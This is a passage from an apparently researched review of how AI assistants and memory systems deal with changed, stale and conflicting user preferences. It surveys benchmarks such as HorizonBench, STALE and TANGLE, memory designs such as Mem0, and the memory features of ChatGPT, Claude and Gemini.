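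The surplus of errors on the old preference also varied with which of three language models wrote the conversations. On questions from OpenAI's o3, 38.2% of errors fell on the old preference, compared with 25.7% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those from Gemini 3 Flash. The latter two sets make up 77% of the test, and on them models chose the old preference about as often as evenly spread errors would predict. The gap in accuracy was steadier, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three sets.

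Using 25% as the benchmark may also hide some failures. That figure is based on models choosing each of the four wrong replies equally often, but the filter favours questions with a tempting wrong reply. If that reply doesn't suit the old preference, fewer errors fall on the one that does. When the researchers loosened the filter so that only three of the five models had to fail, average accuracy rose to 38.9%, and 54.3% of errors fell on the old preference. In another version, which asked about preferences users had expressed within the previous two weeks, 47.7% of errors did. The paper compares both versions with the o3 questions, where the rate was already the highest. A better benchmark would be how often models choose the old preference when they see no history.

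### Leaving only the relevant conversations

A smaller experiment provides much stronger evidence. The researchers took 200 questions about changed preferences and removed every conversation except those that expressed the old preference, mentioned the life event, or expressed the new preference later on. This cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300, which left little to search through. In a further version, they added one sentence in which the user states the new preference. They tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon:

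| Input | Astra: correct | Astra: chose old preference | Gemini: correct | Gemini: chose old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not improve either model, so the length of the history was not limiting them. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for Gemini (3 to 19). When the models had only the relevant conversations, answers based on the old preference made up 52% of Astra's errors and 56% of Gemini's, compared with an average of 29.2% for the 25 models in the main test.

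The result is clearer for Astra than for Gemini. On 195 of the questions, the researchers also tried an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. This didn't change Astra's accuracy, but it raised Gemini's from 57.9% to 62.6%. Stating the change raised Gemini's accuracy to 68.2%, only 5.6 points higher than with the inbox sentence. For Astra, the difference was 21 points.

Astra still got half the questions wrong after reading a sentence that named the new preference, so those errors cannot come from failing to infer the change. Some may come from unclear replies, since the two models identified the intended preference in only about 82% of replies when reading them one at a time. In other cases, Astra may have failed to act on a preference it had identified, a problem that Feng and colleagues found even in the best systems.

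In 91 of the 200 questions, the user had expressed the new preference in a later conversation, so the model did not have to work it out from the event. Astra still answered only 35.2% of these correctly from the relevant conversations, compared with 20.2% of the questions where the event was the only evidence. Gemini scored 65.9% and 51.4% on the same two groups.

### Why retrieval and Mem0 did not help

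The researchers also replaced the full history with ten turns of conversation, chosen by shared words, similarity in meaning, or recency. Accuracy on changed preferences fell for all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the method, and wrong answers more often matched the old preference.

Similarity search is badly suited to unannounced changes. Suppose a user who loves long restaurant dinners becomes a parent and later asks for ideas for Saturday night. The search will find old remarks about restaurants because they match the subject of the request, but it probably won't find the conversation about the baby. In the experiment, a search by shared words found the conversation with the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with an expected 22.1% from picking the same number of turns at random. PersonaMem's users announced their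 changes, which probably explains why retrieval helped there.

GPT-4.1 scored about the same with Mem0's memories (19.9%) as with the full history (19.3%), and random guessing would score 20%. Because GPT-4.1 couldn't answer the questions even with all the evidence, the test could hardly have shown any effect of Mem0.

In a more informative trial, two stronger models, Astra and Gemini, read the relevant conversations from the 200-question experiment and wrote notes about the user, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. They then answered from the notes alone. Astra scored 21.5% from the notes, compared with 27.0% from the conversations themselves, and Gemini scored 42.0%, compared with 58.0%. The notes probably left out details that the models had not recognised as signs of a change.

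### How often events change people's preferences

The 15% chance of change comes from a study of real people that the researchers ran for this purpose. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, daily routine and risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the following survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six preferences again.

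The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that took place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 69.6% with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two and 6.6% with four.

Some ratings would have moved without any event, because people rarely rate everything the same way twice. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of jumping three points by accident, about 18% of events would meet the definition even if no preference had changed. Jumps of that size are probably rarer among careful participants, but the main estimate does not subtract them. Ratings from before and after cancelled events could show how common they are.

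The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Events that people can plan for the next two weeks are likely to be smaller than a restaurant fire or a promotion to chief executive, so the rate for major events could be higher.

### When keeping the old preference is reasonable

If most events don't change preferences, an assistant that keeps the old preference after learning of an event will usually be right. In the events that met the definition, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved by three points or more. Any one rating therefore had about an 8% chance of moving as part of such a change ($0.175 \times 2.6/6$), even though participants had picked preferences they thought the event might affect.

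The assistant also has to guess what the new preference is. Let $c$ be the probability that the preference has changed, and $v$ the probability of guessing the new one correctly if it has. Keeping the old preference is right with probability $1-c$, and switching is right with probability $cv$. If both mistakes are equally bad, the assistant should switch only when

$$c > \frac{1}{1+v}$$

Even with a perfect guess at the new preference ($v = 1$), the assistant should switch only if a change is more likely than not. With a probability of change of $c = 0.08$, it should keep the old preference and will be right 92% of the time.

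But a language model wrote each event in *HorizonBench* specifically to change the preferences in question, so these events are much stronger evidence of a change than an average event would be. *HorizonBench* also tested whether people could infer the new preferences. For each of 60 questions, three annotators saw the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the event. They then chose which of five preferences, including the old one, described the user afterwards. The majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of the questions, and for 83.3% of the 36 questions where the event was the only evidence.

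This is good evidence that the models missed changes that people can see. It doesn't show how much worse than people they are at this, because the annotators had an easier task. They knew which preference was at issue and chose between short descriptions, while the models had to choose between full replies without being told how the replies differed. Asking about the user "after the event" may also have hinted that something had changed. Giving the models the same task as the annotators would make the comparison fair.

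Keeping the old preference was therefore often a mistake in this test, although it would work well for many real users. An assistant trained to do well on a test where 59% of the questions involve a change could learn to abandon preferences too readily. Giving all older statements less weight has a similar drawback, since many old preferences still hold. Unlike a model taking a multiple-choice test, a real assistant can also ask the user whether the preference still applies.

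Repetition also helps show whether a preference has changed. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built simulated users from more than a million social-media interactions, treating an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change. It required about 20 consistent explicit signals, such as likes, or about 100 implicit ones before accepting a long-term preference, but only three explicit signals for a short-term interest such as an upcoming trip. However, some apparent changes in the data may be differences between people rather than changes in one person's taste. To protect privacy, the source dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each simulated user from that pool.

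### When news about one thing undermines another

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested a wider range of outdated memories, including facts about a user's home, health and routine. In each of its 400 scenarios, a later remark invalidates an earlier one without openly contradicting it. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up the utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one area affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg.

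The researchers hid both remarks among unrelated conversations, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three questions about each scenario. One was whether the old information still held ("Does the user still commute by cycling?"). Another was worded as if the old information were still true, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third mentioned neither remark but required the current information, such as a request for a commuting plan for the week. A judge model assessed whether each answer reflected the user's new situation, and its verdicts matched human judgements 95.8% of the time.

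| System | Same subject: asked directly | Same subject: old information assumed | Same subject: must apply new information | Knock-on effect: asked directly | Knock-on effect: old information assumed | Knock-on effect: must apply new information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 3.5% | 23.0% |
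| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0% | 78.0% | 32.0% | 89.0% | 75.0% | 43.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ordinary models, averaging 55.2% overall. It usually identified outdated information when asked about it directly, but used the new information less often when planning. It had more trouble with knock-on effects in all three kinds of question.

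The very low scores on questions that assume the old information are harder to interpret. If a real user asks for a maintenance plan because they ride every day, the request is itself evidence that they do, and it is more recent than the broken leg. Mentioning the leg would be helpful, but a maintenance plan that doesn't mention it is not clearly a mistake.

Many of these scenarios also don't involve a change of preference. The cyclist with the broken leg probably still likes cycling and will want to ride again in a few months, so an assistant that deleted the memory would have to relearn the preference. Other inferences are uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot, which is meant to show that they no longer live there, but they could be on holiday.

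LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems in the study, retrieved the new remark for 67.8% of the questions that required applying it. When it did, the answer was still wrong 78.6% of the time. The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. The related old memory was among the three closest matches to the new remark in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. It therefore kept both memories, with nothing to show which was current.

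CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, makes this decision when new information arrives. It looks for older memories that the new information could affect, including those about other subjects, and keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated information and refusing to assume it was still true. On questions that required applying the new information, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. The memory system in *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a further distinction between preferences that have changed and those the user has asked it to stop using.

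Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead check old memories just before using them. They adapted the knock-on scenarios to a team of AI agents in which one agent leaves and returns after the others have changed the plans. For each memory the returning agent might use, a model looks for later events that could undermine it, then checks whether each one does. Compared with the basic method, this raised accuracy from 70.3% to 88.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 28.3% to 52.3% for a Qwen3.5 model. On another test, where the new information explicitly replaced the old, the check made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy (67.6% without it, 67.7% with it).

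## Conflicts that have no single right answer

An assistant's memories of a user can conflict even after it has discarded the mistaken and outdated ones. Suppose a user likes short answers in the office and long ones at home, and asks how pensions work without saying where they are. Both memories are accurate and current, but which one applies depends on the user's location. The assistant can't resolve this conflict from memory alone, though the user could easily resolve it.

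Setting one memory aside is a remedy for errors and completed changes, but it does harm here. If an assistant deleted either memory, it would be wrong for half of the user's day. It has to keep both, along with the situation in which each applies, and find an acceptable reply before it knows which one applies.

### Split, swinging and disputed memories

In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle such conflicts. Their test, TANGLE, contains 541 cases about 40 invented people. Each case has 8 to 11 core memories, most of which bear on a conflict, and six distracting memories from the same area of life. It also has a request that doesn't mention the conflict.

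In 193 cases, the person's preference depends on the situation. Greg, a seasonal firefighter, usually doesn't drink from Sunday to Thursday and drinks moderately on Fridays and Saturdays. But he also drank on a Wednesday before a day off, and declined on a Friday before an early equipment check. His choice depends on whether he has to work the next morning, which the day of the week only roughly predicts. He asks how to handle drinking around his duty roster, training and recovery.

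In 121 cases, the person repeatedly alternates between behaviours. Ethan, a retired accountant, logged every expense for about three weeks, gave up, and for the next six weeks only checked his bank balance once a week. He returned to detailed logging for two weeks, gave up again, and then tried a third version that lasted about ten days. He now asks for a budgeting system he can maintain. His latest phase is weak evidence of what he will do next because he has not settled on anything, unlike the users in HorizonBench, whose preferences, once changed, stay the same until another event.

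In the other 227 cases, sources disagree. In one, Elena, a nurse, wants clear medicine instructions for her daughter's daycare. The clinic's record rules out ibuprofen, but Elena says the paediatrician advised it and suspects that the clinic mixed in another child's record. Pharmacy records show that the family repeatedly bought children's ibuprofen, but not that it is safe for the child. The sources can't all be right, so these memories are accurate only as reports of what each source said. The disputes in this group are mostly about facts, such as custody arrangements and bank accounts, rather than what the person wants.

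### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

Because several replies can be appropriate, TANGLE has no answer key. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 4 on five abilities: noticing the conflict, explaining it from the memories, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and avoiding unsupported claims about the user. In Greg's case, a firm recommendation that ignores tomorrow's duty scores 0 for matching confidence to the evidence, while advice that covers the main situations scores 4.

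In the first of the test's two tracks, models receive all the memories directly. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o answered the requests, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored every answer. The average totals out of 20 were:

| Kind of conflict | Cases | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference split by context | 193 | 14.79 | 14.96 |
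| Sources that disagree | 227 | 11.92 | 11.58 |
| Behaviour that keeps swinging | 121 | 10.81 | 10.14 |

Even the best model averaged less than 15. Context conflicts may be the easiest because a model can give advice for each situation without knowing which one applies. That would not work in Ethan's case, because the assistant would have to judge how long his next attempt will last.

Models noticed conflicts more reliably than they acted on them. Under both judges, asking for the missing information was the weakest ability of every model. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of distracting memories in 60 of the cases. GPT-5.4's scores show both the gap between noticing and acting and the effect of the distraction:

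| Ability (out of 4) | No distracting memories | Six distracting memories |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| Explaining it | 2.88 | 2.73 |
| Matching confidence to the evidence | 2.12 | 2.02 |
| Asking for the missing information | 1.74 | 1.54 |

The total score across all five abilities fell from 13.26 to 12.63, a small but statistically clear loss. With Opus as judge, it fell from 13.35 to 12.48. The Opus totals imply that the fifth ability, keeping to the memories, fell by about 0.23 points, more than any of the other four, although the paper describes it as comparatively stable.

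The gap was widest for swinging behaviour, where models scored about 3.5 for keeping to the memories but only 0.65 to 1.03 for confidence and 0.65 to 0.69 for asking, depending on the judge. They could describe a history like Ethan's accurately and still recommend a new system as though he would stick to it.

The instructions may have contributed to this by telling the models to respond naturally, "as if you know the user well", which does little to encourage questions. *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much instructions can matter. In one part of its test, GPT-5.4 received only the relevant conversations. It handled 63.9% of contradictory memories correctly with general guidance, and 80.6% when explicitly told to recognise conflicts and seek clarification. The same change raised the smaller GPT-OSS-120B's score from 11.1% to 41.7%. The percentages imply only 36 cases,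 but gains this large suggest that models often fail to raise a conflict because nobody has told them to.

Even with the explicit instructions and all the relevant conversations, GPT-5.4 correctly handled only 68.7% of contradictions across all of SubtleMemory. It scored 94.6% on questions whose time or context showed which memory applied.

### What memory systems leave out

In TANGLE's second track, a memory system has to extract the memories from conversations before the model can use them. TANGLE turned each person's memories into about 65 conversations, spread over 10 to 18 simulated months and mixed with irrelevant ones. Everything the model needed to see the conflict reached it in 91.7% of cases with Letta, 69.1% with Mem0, 47.0% with A-Mem and 46.2% with MemOS.

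A system can save useful facts but leave out the information that conflicts with them. Andre, a factory supervisor, first used a fitness app with others, then kept a log on the fridge, and finally took up walking alone without tracking anything. If the model receives only the information about the walks, they look like a settled preference. Similarly, if a model receives only the clinic's record, nothing in its input shows that anyone disputes the record, so a confident answer to Elena would be a reasonable reading of that input.

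When the models received both sides of a conflict, they identified and explained it about equally well with all four systems. Most of the difference between the systems therefore arises before the model starts to answer. SubtleMemory supports this, since all eleven memory set-ups it tested preserved contradictory memories less often than any other kind. Storing both sides is not enough, because the system must also retrieve them. A-Mem, which keeps the original conversations as well as its notes, preserved 83.8% of the contradictions that GPT-5.4 could handle when given all the evidence. Retrieval succeeded for only 71.9% of those preserved, so about 60% of the contradictions were both preserved and retrieved.

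### Why recency, majority and source priority fail

Yang and colleagues tried a simple rule for each kind of conflict. They used the latest phase when behaviour swung back and forth, the majority of memories when preferences depended on context, and a fixed ranking of sources when sources disagreed. Each rule picks one side and discards the information that made the conflict important.

If a model follows the most recent preference, its advice depends on when the user asks. Such a model would have favoured detailed logging in Ethan's third week and weekly balance checks in his fifth. Giving older memories less weight has the same flaw when none of the user's phases lasts, however the weights are calculated.

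A count of memories shows how often a situation has come up, but not whether it applies now. Suppose Greg has to work the next morning on five nights out of seven. An assistant that follows the majority of its memories would always advise him not to drink, which is needlessly strict on the other two nights. If his roster changed, the same rule could lead it to recommend drinking before duty. In TANGLE, a majority vote among memories was tied in 28.0% of context cases, and the margin was at most one memory in 71.5%.

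A fixed ranking of sources fails because a source's reliability varies from case to case. Ranking official records first would mean accepting the clinic's record even if it belongs to another child. Siding with the majority of sources is no safer. Two bank employees told Amina, a grocery shop owner, that her account is a business account, but her accountant has a printed summary that classes it as personal. The employees could be repeating the same mistake, and the summary could be out of date. A written statement from the bank would settle the matter.

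The researchers also tested policies that always ask or always keep the alternatives open. These policies avoid a premature choice, but they treat Ethan's budget and Elena's medicine alike. A program that searched the memories for opposing words found only 18.1% of the conflicts, because memories can conflict without using opposite words.

The rules' low scores are weaker evidence than these examples. TANGLE's scoring penalises commitment under uncertainty, so a rule that always commits is bound to do badly, and TANGLE warns against treating the scores as a general ranking of policies. The rules may still work well on other conflicts. For example, favouring the most recent preference may work well when a user announces a lasting change.

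### Choosing among six actions

Yang and colleagues propose a policy that picks an action to suit each conflict. It has two stages, both carried out by the same language model:

$$(z, a) = \pi_{\text{decide}}(M, q), \qquad r = \pi_{\text{write}}(M, q, z, a)$$

The first stage reads the memories $M$ and the request $q$, writes a short note $z$ on what is uncertain and what information is missing, and chooses an action $a$. The second stage uses all of these to write the reply $r$. The model is not told which kind of conflict it faces. The first stage is instructed to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would be more serious.

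The six actions might look like this in TANGLE's cases:

| Action | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Commit | Tell a restaurant owner never to filter emails about her child's tuition, since that wish has stayed the same throughout |
| Give conditional advice | Tell Greg to skip alcohol before a working day and that moderate drinking fits his usual rule before a day off |
| Clarify | Ask a designer which of this week's projects matter most to them before assigning the long blocks of time |
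| Verify | Tell Elena to confirm the current instructions with the paediatrician |
| Defer | Leave a dialysis patient's calendar open until the clinic confirms the treatment days |
| Suggest a reversible trial | Have Ethan log only healthcare costs for two weeks, then decide whether to continue |

In the dialysis case, the patient mentions treatment on Tuesday and Thursday mornings, while a research coordinator reports Monday, Wednesday and Friday afternoons. Deferring can prevent a model from trying to satisfy every memory with a weekly plan that looks tidy but is impossible to follow.

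The researchers compared the policy with direct answers from three models, using the same memories and GPT-5.4 as the judge. With the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 improved in confidence and in coverage of the information the decision depended on, with the largest gains on swinging behaviour and disputed sources. GPT-4o improved in confidence, asking and keeping to the memories, but remained weakest on swinging behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in confidence, but its coverage got worse, so it gained little overall.

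The actions the models chose help to explain the differences. Sonnet suggested a reversible trial in 68% of cases of swinging behaviour, gave conditional advice in 52% of context cases, and recommended verification in 74% of disputes between sources. GPT-4o gave conditional advice in 68% of cases of swinging behaviour, but advice such as "if you feel motivated, log everything" is not much help in those cases. Gemini committed to one answer in 37% of cases of swinging behaviour and 40% of disputes between sources.

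It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the two stages themselves. The models used for comparison received no advice about conflicts, and the results from SubtleMemory suggest that better instructions in a single prompt could achieve some of the same gain. A fairer test would give the list of actions to a model that answers in one step.

### Invented people, model judges and the cost of questions

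A language model wrote TANGLE's memories to contain conflicts, so the test cannot show how often such conflicts occur among real users. Harry and Feng warn that tests on simulated people may misrepresent the groups whose behaviour depends most on context. This applies to TANGLE because many of its people are shift workers, carers or seasonal workers. The test also shuffles the memories and leaves out exact dates, which some real memory systems record. Without dates, a swing is harder to recognise, so the scores for swinging behaviour may be lower than they would be in practice.

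TANGLE's use of models as judges could also bias its results. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges favour their own outputs even when the criteria are completely objective. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. TANGLE's two judges come from the same companies as two of the five models they rate, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, so its ranking of models deserves some caution. But self-preference can't easily explain the main finding, since both judges rated asking as the weakest ability of all five models, including the three from other companies.

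The judges agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 between their totals, but they could disagree about a single answer. Riley, a student who kept restarting and dropping the same piano routine, asked how to keep improving. With distracting memories in the input, GPT-4o's answer included more personal details, such as pop arrangements and printed fingering guides, but still didn't ask why the routine kept failing. As judges, GPT-5.4 gave this answer 11, up from 8 for the answer without distractions, while Opus gave it 7, down from 9.

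Two human annotators gave the same score 59.1% of the time and came within one point of each other 85.8% of the time. Two people choosing scores at random would come within one point 52% of the time, so the scale is usable but imprecise. These figures measure agreement between people and don't show how well the judge models agree with them.

The most serious objection is that the scoring rewards questions and details that the user may not need. Suppose Greg asks how to plan around a roster, and a model tells him not to drink before a working day but says that moderate drinking is fine otherwise. This is Greg's own rule and fully answers his question, but because the reply asks nothing, it gets 0 for asking and can score at most 16 out of 20. For swinging behaviour, full marks for noticing require details such as the number of cycles, but few people who want a simple budget also want to hear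 how many they have abandoned. Some of the low scores for asking may therefore reflect good judgement about when a question is unnecessary, though others clearly don't, since Elena's case can't be settled without checking.

Users may also find questions tiresome, which the earlier rule for asking already takes into account. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that questions can also make users less critical of the answers. In its experiment, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat, with an assistant that asked half of them two questions before answering. Those who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and more often accepted them unchanged, including answers that broke a stated requirement. They were more likely to accept such a mistake when a question had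 covered that part of the decision.

The experiment used a few carefully selected questions, each with two ready-made options, so longer questioning could still annoy people. The assistant also tailored its answers to the replies, which could account for some of the satisfaction. Still, TANGLE gives credit for a good question without taking into account whether the user will then check the answer less carefully. For Elena, less careful checking could matter more than the few seconds it takes to reply.

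### When one answer is recoverable, or no answer is allowed

Other tests of conflicting memories do have a right answer. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12 users with histories of about 204,000 tokens each. In some conflicts, something about the user has changed, and the latest state is correct. In others, a later statement falsely contradicts a fixed fact, such as a birthplace, and the earlier statement is correct. In the third group, a preference depends on context, as when someone drinks coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The question names the drink and asks when the user prefers it, so memory contains everything needed to answer.

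MemOS did best of six memory systems, averaging 55.4% over the three groups. One of the researchers, Zhiyu Li, is also the first author of the paper that introduced MemOS. MemOS scored 84.5% on context questions but returned both sides together for fewer than half of TANGLE's conflicts. The two results are compatible because a context question needs only one memory, such as that the user prefers coffee in the morning.

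A single-answer test can also give credit to a system that didn't detect the conflict. Memobase gave the correct fixed fact despite a false contradiction 41.7% of the time, but detected the contradiction only 6.9% of the time. Such a system might give Elena the right instruction without warning her that the daycare has a different one on file.

A third kind of test has right answers but lets the assistant decline to give one. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) simulated 480 people, each with five records of the same month: a profile, a planner, a self-report, an objective log and a device log. Each source distorts the truth differently. For instance, plans are optimistic, and self-reports overstate sleep and exercise. The assistant must either answer or skip questions such as how many nights the person slept at least seven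 hours.

The best method learned each source's distortions from people whose true behaviour was known. For example, it estimated how often a self-report of 20 or more good nights came from someone who had fewer. It then combined the sources with Bayes' rule. When it had to answer every question, it was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the best language model. The majority answer across sources was right about 69% of the time, worse than using the single best source for each question (77.3%), because several biased sources can outvote an accurate one. Telling language models how each source was biased raised their accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.9 points.

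When skipping was allowed, the learned method answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. The best language model was wrong more often but skipped less, answering 95.4% and getting 71.0% right. Skipping reduced the learned method's wrong answers from about 20% of all questions to 12%, but it also reduced its right answers from 80% to 67%. Skipping was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. That is surely true for a question about a child's medicine, but probably not for one about last month's sleep. Even where skipping is justified, it would leave Elena without an answer, whereas advice to verify would at least tell her to call the paediatrician.

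## Methods for weighing and combining conflicting signals

An assistant can resolve conflicting signals when it stores them or when it retrieves them to answer a request. Its developers can also train it to expect such conflicts. If the assistant resolves a conflict before storing the signals, its memory stays small, but it loses the evidence it would need to notice a mistake. Each method also depends on a guess about whether the conflict comes from a slip, a change of mind or a difference in context.

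### Overwriting old memories or keeping them

Mem0, the memory system that appears in several of the tests above, originally settled conflicts as it stored them. After each exchange, as Chhikara, Khant and colleagues explain in *Mem0* (2025), a language model reads the new messages, a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system fetches the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses one of four operations:

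| Operation | When the model should choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | No equivalent memory exists | Store "user is vegetarian" |
| UPDATE | The fact adds to an existing memory | Change it to "user is vegetarian and avoids dairy" |
| DELETE | The fact contradicts an existing memory | Remove it after the user says "I eat meat again" |
| NOOP (no operation) | The fact changes nothing | The user mentions being vegetarian a second time |

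Deletion works well when the user announces a change, but it works badly for noise, because one misread remark can remove a preference the user has expressed for a year. It is even worse for preferences that depend on context. If a user wants short answers in the office and long ones at home, the evening's request can delete the office memory, and the next morning's request can delete the home memory. For a user like Ethan, who kept restarting his budget, only his latest system would remain on record. NOOP also loses information. Six requests for short answers leave the same single memory as one, so the assistant cannot count them.

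Chhikara and colleagues' second version stores facts as a graph of relationships, such as "Alice lives in San Francisco". When new information contradicts a relationship, this version marks that relationship as invalid but keeps it, so the assistant can still answer questions about the past.

In April 2026, Mem0 dropped its UPDATE and DELETE operations and now only adds memories. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting sometimes erased key information, and deletion sometimes removed facts that would matter later. When a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the system now keeps both cities, so it can work out that "your old neighborhood" means New York.

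Mem0's overall score on LongMemEval, a test of memory within and across conversations, rose from 67.8 to 94.4, and its score on updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6. The same release also changed how Mem0 searches its memories, so we can't tell how much of these gains came from keeping old facts. On BEAM, a test with much longer histories, the new version scored 88.3 at a million tokens for following preferences but only 35.7 for resolving contradictions, its lowest score across ten categories. At ten million tokens, the two scores were 90.4 and 32.5.

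The low scores are consistent with a design that only adds memories, which keeps both sides of a contradiction and leaves the choice until the assistant has to answer. Mem0 handles this by ranking current information higher at retrieval. It also warns developers that the number of memories will keep growing. For those with a limit, it suggests expiry dates or periodic clean-ups, which would reintroduce deletion, based on age. The system in *Memanto* (2026) dates each new entry and checks it for conflicts when storing it.

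Blending is a gentler alternative to deletion. Lou and Li (2025), in *Dynamic LSTM-based Memory Encoder For Long-term LLM Interactions*, represent everything known about a user's preferences as one list of numbers, $M$, and mix in each new preference, $E$:

$$M_t = f_t \odot M_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot E_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each number in the list separately. The "forget gate" $f_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each number, so a well-trained system could overwrite what it has stored about food without changing what it has stored about writing style. With a gate value of 0.8, a preference keeps about a third of its original weight after five more updates.

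This would suit a taste that drifts slowly. For the user with two settings, it would produce answers of medium length, which are wrong in both. In any case, the memory did not learn, and its accuracy at predicting which category of preference applied stayed at about 1% on held-out data. The part that detects whether a remark contains a preference was 90% accurate, though it missed "helll nahhh" as a reply to "Do you like liverpool?"

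### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini update memories

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, saved a list of memories during conversations, mostly in response to strong cues such as "remember". OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, says these memories tended to go stale. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they could also contradict one another.

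ChatGPT now uses a background process to draw on many past conversations and update what it remembers about the user over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Dates don't help in the same way with a preference for long answers, because it has no set end. The original chats stay in the user's history, so a later revision could recover something that an earlier one dropped.

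In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI's example of this ability is a vegetarian asking for meal ideas, which involves no conflicting signals.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how users can correct what ChatGPT remembers about them. They can type a correction into a summary of its memory or highlight a passage to correct. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. Below some answers, ChatGPT lists sources such as a past chat or a saved memory, and users can mark one as not relevant. This is useful when a preference is accurate but doesn't apply to the current answer, since deleting it would also remove it from answers where it does apply.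 But the summary leaves out some details, and the list may not show everything that shaped an answer, so users can't always find the memory behind a bad reply.

Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat. Until August 2026, it summarised conversations after they ended, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can read, edit or delete each topic, or tell Claude in a chat what to change, and the correction applies to every later conversation. This works well for Anthropic's example, a company's new name. But a user who changes "prefers short answers" to "prefers long answers" one evening will probably get long answers at work the next morning. To avoid this, they have to specify in the memory when they want long answers.

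Projects roughly separate memory by context. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a Claude project uses its own memory and the user's general memory, but not the memory of other projects. What Claude learns inside a project can still appear in chats outside it, unless the user turns off "Use account memory" for that project. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats inside a project can't use memory from outside it, and chats outside can't use memory from the project. A user could separate the two preferences manually by doing all their office work in one such project.

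By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health in its memory, so it would not remember a gluten allergy unless the user had turned on the setting that allows this. If its memory lists no dietary restrictions, that is therefore only weak evidence that the user has none.

Gemini users can enter facts in the settings or ask the assistant to remember something during a chat, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google also offers memory of past chats and a memory summary that users can view and manage. A deleted Gemini chat stops influencing later answers after a short delay, according to *How Gemini Remembers You (and When It Won't)*, a guide from the software vendor MemoryPlugin. Claude's memories remain after the conversation they came from is deleted, and ChatGPT's saved memories can too. In either assistant, an outdated preference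 may therefore still affect answers after the user deletes the chat it came from.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its help pages which memory prevails when two conflict, so users can't predict the result, though they can correct it.

### Weighting evidence by age

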